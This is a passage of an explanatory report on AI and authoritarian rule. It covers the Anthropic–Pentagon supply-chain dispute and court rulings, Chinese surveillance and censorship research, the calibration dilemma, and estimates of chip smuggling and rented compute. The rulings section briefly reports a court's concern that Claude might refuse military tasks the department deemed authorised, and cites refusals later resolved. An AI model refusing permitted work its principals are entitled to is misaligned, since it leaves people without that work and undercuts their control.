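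Amodei argues that Americans need new protections against AI surveillance, even though the US Constitution already bars unreasonable searches. For example, he says the government could probably record everything people say to each other in public without breaking the Constitution. This used to matter little because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. He would support a new civil-liberties law, or even a constitutional amendment.

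American judges might not allow what Amodei describes. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police for using aircraft to film the movements of nearly everyone in the city, even though they were in plain view. But that court split 8 to 7, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on anything like Amodei's example. Passing a law would be safer than relying on future judges to rule the same way.

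His rule barely addresses foreigners, whom American agencies may already monitor abroad without individual warrants. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a use of AI makes a democracy more like its adversaries, and a government that wanted to monitor its critics would be unlikely to admit that its programme did so.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic soon faced that question in practice. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar contracts that month. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put terms allowing any lawful use into its AI contracts.

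Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed. In February Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and announced that it was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence work. The formal designations followed in March, under two laws.

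The government argues mainly that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's managers. If a company could veto lawful military operations, it would have a power that no democratic process gave it. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, Anthropic's clauses would do little in practice except give the company a say.

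Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, also supports a practical argument that the armed forces shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A commander can't stop to negotiate over whether a search for enemy agents counts as mass surveillance. Anthropic's own warnings arguably help the government's case, because the more AI resembles a decisive weapon, the stranger it seems to let a private firm set the terms of its use. A Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI when it backed the Pentagon in court, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

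Anthropic replies that "lawful" permits too much. In a February statement, Amodei noted that agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued more narrowly that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets without a person involved.

The executive branch also has considerable freedom to decide what the law allows. For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, with approval from a court that met in secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A contract that permitted all lawful uses would probably have permitted the programme while it ran.

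The government is right that a company shouldn't have the final say on military policy, but a supplier that rejects a customer's terms isn't setting policy, because the customer can buy elsewhere. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcement, and days later they added language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. So the Pentagon had an alternative and evidently accepted some written limits. Blacklisting Anthropic went well beyond ending its contract, because it also stopped other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

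A law against AI-powered mass surveillance would address much of both sides' concern, because elected representatives would have set the limit and the company would have less need for a contract clause. V-Dem's findings about Congress suggest that such a law is the remedy least likely to come soon.

### The rulings so far

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains the difference.

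| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The statute didn't allow the designation, which also punished the company for its speech | The department had enough evidence of a security risk |

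Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had set out to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

The appeals court in Washington didn't need to find that Anthropic intended sabotage. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

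The evidence was weaker than this may suggest. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court held that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

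On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, is among those supporting the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

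Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

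The ruling also makes one proposed remedy for AI-enabled coups harder to adopt. Davidson and his co-authors want models that refuse to help anyone seize power, including their own government. In the principles it published in January 2026 for its general-purpose models, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse such requests even from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If the government can treat built-in refusals as a security risk, a company that wants military contracts has a strong reason to leave them out.

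### Whether the objection defeats the case

The objection does little to weaken the claim about repression, since denying a tool to the Chinese police helps Chinese dissidents whatever the American government does at home. It does more to weaken the hope that democracies will use a decisive lead well. If the United States gained overwhelming power and then became authoritarian, no other country could resist it. Someone who thinks this is a serious possibility has reason to prefer a rough balance between the United States and China, even if that means a better-armed China. But a balance would still leave each power free to repress its own people. Chinese AI would not protect an American whose government was reading his messages, and he would need courts, elections and officials who could still refuse an order.

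The objection weakens the most ambitious version of the case for restriction and adds a duty to restrain democratic governments too. An advocate can consistently support denying chips to China, limiting the American government's use of AI by law, and preventing any one leader or company from having sole control of the best systems. The comparison with China still favours the United States, where Anthropic could sue the defence secretary and win in one court, but that advantage depends on institutions that V-Dem found were weakening in 2025.

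The duty also affects how governments should write the restrictions, because controlling who gets AI requires legal powers that a president can use at home. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and a supply-chain law to punish it for its contract terms. If advocates win faster and broader powers to use against China, future presidents would probably have them too. Congress could reduce this danger by defining the powers narrowly, requiring officials to give reasons for their decisions and letting courts review those decisions quickly.

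If Americans could no longer remove their government in a fair election, the claim that democracies are safer holders of advanced AI would no longer support American access to it. By the same reasoning that supports the policy, other democracies should then restrict that access. They have some means to do so, since a Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's best chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it builds in San Diego.

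## Evidence on whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Most of the evidence on whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule comes from China, where police have been buying digital surveillance tools for more than 20 years. Local governments publish many of their contracts, so researchers can compare places that bought more of these tools, or got them earlier, with places that didn't. They have found that the tools help police prevent protests and arrest activists. But their main data end by 2021 and cover face recognition, cameras and police databases. The evidence on language models is newer, and mostly shows what governments have tried to do with them.

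### Face recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found some 28,000 that police and other security bodies had awarded to face-recognition companies. They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports.

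Police bought more face recognition after unrest. In a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it), about 18 more incidents than usual in one quarter led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next. A year after buying face recognition, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the argument that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people, though on a small scale.

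It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most face recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what police have already bought. They predicted unrest from 18 weather measurements and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.

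Weather that favoured protest led to more unrest, but this effect was smaller where police had already bought a lot of face recognition. It was about a quarter smaller where past purchases of face recognition were one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher. A similar increase in face recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies didn't either, so the result probably isn't due to some places being richer or keener on technology.

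Given the paper's margins of error, face recognition could have reduced the effect of the weather by anything from almost nothing to about half. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so places that bought more might also have changed in other ways that made protest harder. The study measured local unrest, and only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. It did not test whether the government would have survived without the technology. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

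They also found that repression helped the industry. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. One reason may be that such contracts give companies access to police data, which they can use to improve other products.

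This advantage may not carry over to advanced AI. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, argued that censorship under authoritarian rule generally holds back research by restricting the flow of ideas, but that surveillance can partly make up for this by supplying large amounts of data. They expected China to catch up with the United States if progress depended mainly on data, and to stay behind if it depended on new ideas. Police footage is very useful for training face recognition, but language models learn mostly from text.

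### Arrests and public services

China began building its surveillance system long before it had good face recognition. The Golden Shield Project, which started operating in 2003, linked population records to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a police blacklist booked a train to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted local officers, who could stop him. Later phases added street cameras.

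Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance changes how a dictator treats everyone, including people who would never protest. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from people with minor complaints has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example by spending on welfare. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

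To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they got the system with counties that hadn't got it yet. His main findings were:

- Security spending rose by 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties that finished the first phase early. The range reflects two methods, which Xu treats as lower and upper bounds.
- Counties that got street cameras early had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. The average county had 0.13, so the number nearly doubled.
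- Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system.
- The total shortfall in spending on welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so counties weren't just moving money to the police.

The percentage increase in arrests is large, but it amounts to few people. About 660 counties and districts piloted the cameras, so 0.1 more prisoners in each comes to 66 a year, although many cases never become public. By 2017, counties with and without the pilot had similar numbers of political prisoners. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have been installing cameras by then.

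The counties that finished early may have had more ambitious police chiefs, and Xu's methods can reduce the bias this would cause but not remove it. Much of the first phase was also record matching and keyword searching, which few people would now call AI. Still, his finding about welfare supports part of Drago and Laine's economic argument. If rulers share wealth because they fear revolt, better surveillance could make ordinary citizens poorer even if police never arrest them.

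Surveillance can also discourage dissent without an arrest. Xu reported experiments in which digital monitoring and human informers both deterred people from taking part in politics (talk summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar*, 2022). He thinks digital monitoring can spread quickly because people find it less intrusive and so resist it less. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring at first makes Chinese citizens more likely to follow routine rules, but that this effect partly fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

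### Xinjiang and Moscow

In Xinjiang, officials used a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose people for mass detention. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that police used with the platform and had specialists reverse-engineer it. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), it reported that the app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or who left their registered area without permission. The authorities also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

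According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious" in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for what the government called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

These documents show that digital surveillance can contribute to repression on an enormous scale, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A computer can flag high electricity use with a simple rule, without learning from data. The government also relied on a huge number of people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 police and security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in a year, and the Communist Party sent over a million officials to stay in the homes of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The government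 might have carried out mass detention without the platform, though officials would have found it harder to examine the whole population and coordinate the arrests.

Nobody outside the Chinese government can test this properly. Sania and colleagues acknowledge that their study of the platform has gaps because it relies on public information about a covert system.

Russian police have used face recognition to find individual protesters. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police identified him from pictures posted online, apparently using face recognition, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. His case shows that the technology can make even a peaceful, one-man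 protest risky, but not how many other people it deterred.

### Exports of surveillance AI

Amodei fears that other autocracies will become more repressive by buying Chinese surveillance systems. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international sales of such technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The paper compares mature democracies with autocracies and weak democracies, which it treats as one group.

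| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals for surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did, partly because they buy more advanced technology of every kind. After allowing for this, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI, especially from China. American exports showed no such bias. But China was the seller in only about a quarter of autocracies' and weak democracies' deals, so they would still have had many other sellers if China had stopped exporting.

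Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy the systems from China in years when they had more unrest. Their purchases hadn't been rising beforehand, and they didn't buy more of other advanced technologies from China in those years. This suggests that they bought the systems to control the unrest.

Democratic institutions in these countries tended to weaken at the same time. That doesn't show that Chinese technology weakened them, since a government that is already cracking down would probably both buy cameras and pressure judges. The study also counts each deal equally, so a few cameras for a bridge can count as much as a system for a whole capital city. Some of the buyers were private companies.

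Newer evidence suggests that China's exports now go well beyond face recognition. Documents leaked in September 2025 from the Chinese company Geedge Networks show that it had supplied internet-filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. These systems can block websites and identify people who use tools to get around censorship.

### Language models in censorship and propaganda

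Researchers can easily test how Chinese chatbots censor their answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused to answer about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. The censorship works in the sense that it gives users less information.

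The best evidence on whether censorship changes what people believe is from before chatbots. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). The tools alone had little effect, because most students didn't look for political news. But students whom the researchers encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed considerably. If many people now get their news from a chatbot, a censored one could keep them from coming across such information.

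Chinese organisations are also building models to find sensitive posts. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a database of 133,000 examples that a researcher had found on an unprotected server. The examples were meant for a language model that would look for complaints about subjects such as pollution, labour disputes and corrupt police. One used the saying "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", which a filter looking for banned words would probably miss. The database doesn't show who was using the model or how often it was right.

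In *The Party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported that Chinese technology companies use AI for much of their censorship and sell censorship tools to other firms. It also found that the government supports work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what people say in them. Few Chinese officials can read these languages, and the models could remove that obstacle to monitoring. ASPI relied largely on public documents, which are better evidence of what officials want than of what their systems can do.

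AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can see what customers ask their models to do. Several of OpenAI's reports describe accounts that it links to China:

- In February 2025 it described people who had used ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. They claimed that the tool sent reports of protests in Western countries to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.
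- The same report described an operation that wrote articles criticising the United States and got some of them published in mainstream Latin American news outlets.
- In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs by comparing transport bookings with police records. OpenAI didn't know whether anyone had built the system.
- In February 2026 it described a user, apparently connected to Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to keep notes on a campaign against critics abroad. According to the notes, hundreds of people ran thousands of fake accounts, and some posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

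OpenAI matched some of the notes to real activity online, so parts of the campaign against critics abroad took place. But the notes describe a large human workforce, and ChatGPT refused the user's request to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI has found that most propaganda operations it has shut down attracted few readers. The articles in Latin America reached a real audience, though nobody has shown that they changed anyone's opinion.

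These reports probably leave out the most important uses. OpenAI sees only the users in China who get around its restrictions. No AI company can see how a security agency uses an open-weight model on its own computers. The lack of evidence that language models have made repression more effective is therefore only weak evidence that they haven't.

### The calibration dilemma

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI helps autocracies most because they can use it without answering to courts or the public. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the most detailed case against this assumption in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They accept that digital surveillance can help a regime identify and silence opponents, at least in the short run, but doubt that AI can reliably predict who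 will become a threat.

A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which police act. If the threshold is low, police bother or arrest many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, they miss real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that more data and better engineering can't remove it.

The problem is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of a billion are organising protests, and a detector catches 99% of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often it wrongly flags everyone else.

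| Share of other people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Organisers caught | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 99,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 99,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 99,000 | 91% |

Even the detector in the top row would be useful to the police, because it would raise the share of organisers from one in 10,000 among everyone screened to one in 100 among those flagged. If the police then ran a second check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the people left on the list would be organisers. A language model could do this by reading the messages of everyone on the list. But the two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a historian who reads about the Tiananmen Square killings.

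The assumption that a detector would catch 99% of organisers is also optimistic. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. Developers would struggle to measure how many organisers the detector missed, because the police only have records of the ones they caught. A detector trained on those records might be good at finding people who resemble past dissidents but often miss organisers who don't.

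The mistakes would also affect some people more than others. In the ECPS interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, the political scientist says that AI relies on past data and averages, so automated government tends to handle typical cases well and put minorities and unusual people at a disadvantage.

A government may not care whether it misjudges people. In Xinjiang, officials treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious and detained huge numbers of people, yet no backlash forced them to stop. Uyghurs are less than 1% of China's population and had almost no way to resist. Arbitrary arrests might even frighten others into obedience. So the dilemma seems to limit a government mainly when it misjudges people whose cooperation it needs.

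### The end of zero-Covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China goes through "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten controls around sensitive moments, provoke a backlash and then loosen them abruptly. Local officials have a reason to be too strict because Beijing judges them by whether they prevent unrest. Their main example is the zero-Covid policy, under which local officials enforced lockdowns and other strict controls for nearly three years. In November 2022, people across China protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without words that officials could forbid. On 7 December, amid growing economic and administrative strain, the government announced it was lifting many of the controls.

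An incident in Zhengzhou that June fits their argument well. Phone apps gave everyone a coloured health code, and people with a red code couldn't travel or enter public places. Officials in the city gave red codes to more than 1,300 people, many of whom wanted to protest because local banks had frozen their savings. This caused outrage across the country, and the authorities punished five officials. The codes had stopped people from gathering, but using them so openly embarrassed the government.

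Zero-Covid as a whole is weaker evidence. The apps were meant to find people who might be infected, not potential protesters. Lockdowns affected everyone in a neighbourhood, so they caused far more anger than singling out a few activists would have. The government also had other reasons to abandon the policy, since the Omicron variant was spreading despite its controls and the economy was suffering.

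The protests show that one of the world's largest surveillance systems didn't prevent a nationwide movement. Afterwards, according to The New York Times, police used face recognition and phone location data to trace people who had taken part, including some who had covered their faces. Surveillance may therefore be more effective at stopping people from protesting again than at preventing the first protest.

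### Informers and misleading data

China's surveillance still depends heavily on people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates from local government records that about 1% of the population serve as informers, roughly the same share as in East Germany in 1989, although many provide little useful information. Pei argues that cameras and databases work well in China because the Communist Party has members in nearly every neighbourhood, workplace and university who can act on what the technology finds. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, similarly describes a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organisations.

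If Pei is right, a dictator with a weaker party would gain less from buying the same equipment. But most of Pei's records predate language models that could read and summarise messages, so they can't show how many informers China will need in future.

A ruler's own data can also mislead him. *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this problem worse. People who fear a ruler hide bad news from him, and a model trained on what they say and write will reflect what they pretend to believe. If the ruler relies on the model, he may become more confident in a mistaken policy. The article says that democracies have other problems with AI, but that elections and a free press give their leaders information that is harder to ignore.

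The official statistics of authoritarian governments show how bad the underlying data can be. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared reported economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%. Some of this is propaganda, and their leaders may have better figures. But Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador in 2007 that he didn't trust his own province's growth figures and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead.

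Censorship adds to the problem because, as Karpa and colleagues note, a central government without some independent sources can become dependent on local officials or the security services for information, and they may use this to pursue their own aims. China has partly avoided this by allowing some criticism online while deleting posts that might lead to collective action. The central government learns from the criticism where officials are unpopular. The political scientist Eddie Yang describes a similar problem for AI. The more a government represses people, the less they reveal, and the worse its models become at recognising dissent.

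### Which limits better AI would remove

Better AI would most easily reduce the number of people a government needs to read messages, watch video and write reports. Chinese police forces hired fewer officers after they bought face recognition. Language models can do much more of this work, and could also follow coded language as it changes. But police would still have to make arrests, and friends who talked face to face without their phones would be hard to monitor.

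More accurate models would also reduce false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that some errors would remain and that officials would still have to choose a threshold. But that choice is much easier if half of the people a system flags are real organisers than if only 1% are. A better model can catch more opponents while flagging fewer innocent people, so the dilemma could become much less severe without disappearing.

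A sudden mass movement would be harder to predict. Economist Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argued that the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone because people had hidden their opinions from each other, and many joined only after seeing others join. A model that could infer private opinions might warn a ruler that a revolt was possible. Predicting which event would trigger one would still be difficult, because most of the eventual participants wouldn't yet have decided to join.

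AI could also help a ruler detect false reports from officials. It could compare each county's reported harvest with satellite images, much as Li Keqiang compared growth figures with electricity use. Officials would try to manipulate the new measures, but several independent ones would be harder to fake. A ruler might learn more about public opinion from private messages than from a survey, until people realised he was reading them.

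Better AI would not make a ruler want to hear bad news. If he punished officials for model results that contradicted him, they would adjust the models or stop showing him the results. He could still use AI to find and arrest his opponents, since that requires accurate information about them but not about whether his policies are working. He might therefore stay in power longer while governing worse.

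## Evidence on whether access can be denied

Controls on chips can be worth having even if smugglers get many chips past them. If a country gets a third of the chips it wants this way, it still has to do without the rest. But if one copy of a model's weights leaks, whoever has it can make as many more as they like.

### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined processing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

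Epoch got there in two ways:

- It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false claims and scaled the total up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave 530,000.
- It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell. This gave 700,000.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because each has a range of about tenfold and both rely on some of the same press reports. The first also depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the trade. Epoch based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to smuggling.

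Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, the Megaspeed case and one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing two figures in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Epoch's list of allegations includes the whole $2.5 billion, but its model assumes that between half and all of it reached China. The defendants have not been convicted.

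Other estimates vary widely. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the US security think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, assuming the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips' power use. If it also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, the number would be much lower.

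Customs records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Gaps between countries' trade figures are common, but they are rarely this large.

In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and said that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found, and a share of worldwide sales is the wrong measure of how much smuggling helps China. Epoch estimates that 3% of the world's compute was enough to increase China's by half.

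### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 were mostly Blackwell chips, so together they would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s.

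A chip that an inspector hasn't seen could be in a warehouse or with another customer rather than in China. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

US officials began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. But the department didn't add Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By then Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she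 was a spy, and China calls the accusation groundless. In listing the companies, the department cited a risk that they would divert chips but did not say they had done so.

Huang testified in public, under oath, on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He blamed leaks somewhere along a complicated supply chain. He also said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect its shipments, which led Nvidia's top lawyer to stop sales. But he said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

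Huang's remarks two days earlier are less certain, because he answered House members' questions behind closed doors. Representative Gregory Meeks told reporters that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China but had not specifically said that any were Nvidia's. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the lawmakers plan to release a transcript. Huang's clear admission about Nvidia's own chips comes from the public hearing, so it does not depend on Meeks's account.

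In November 2025, Huang had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. His change of position matters because he had a strong interest in maintaining that there was none. But he gave no number, so his testimony is consistent with both Epoch's lowest and highest estimates.

### Rented chips abroad

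Chinese companies have been able to use the best American chips more easily by renting them in other countries, which was generally legal until the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) said that chips could sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

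The models themselves contain some evidence. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies for traces of the hardware configurations used in training. He found signs of Blackwell chips in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4, among others. These signs can't show where the chips were, so the companies could have rented them legally abroad, used smuggled ones, or both. They also don't show that the companies used only Nvidia chips.

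Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent. The analysis *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low end is about equal to Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips, which excludes rented ones.

A rough cross-check suggests that the true figure is near the low end. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both chips in China and chips that Chinese firms can use remotely, for a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply that about 2 million were in China at the end of 2025, which would leave roughly 800,000 rented abroad. But ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten, so the difference could easily be wrong.

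Much of this access was legal because of a gap in the law, which a government can close more easily than it can catch smugglers. The operators are large, known companies with contracts and billing records, and a training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks. The new rule took effect only in November, so it's too early to know how well it works.

### Subsidiaries and distillation

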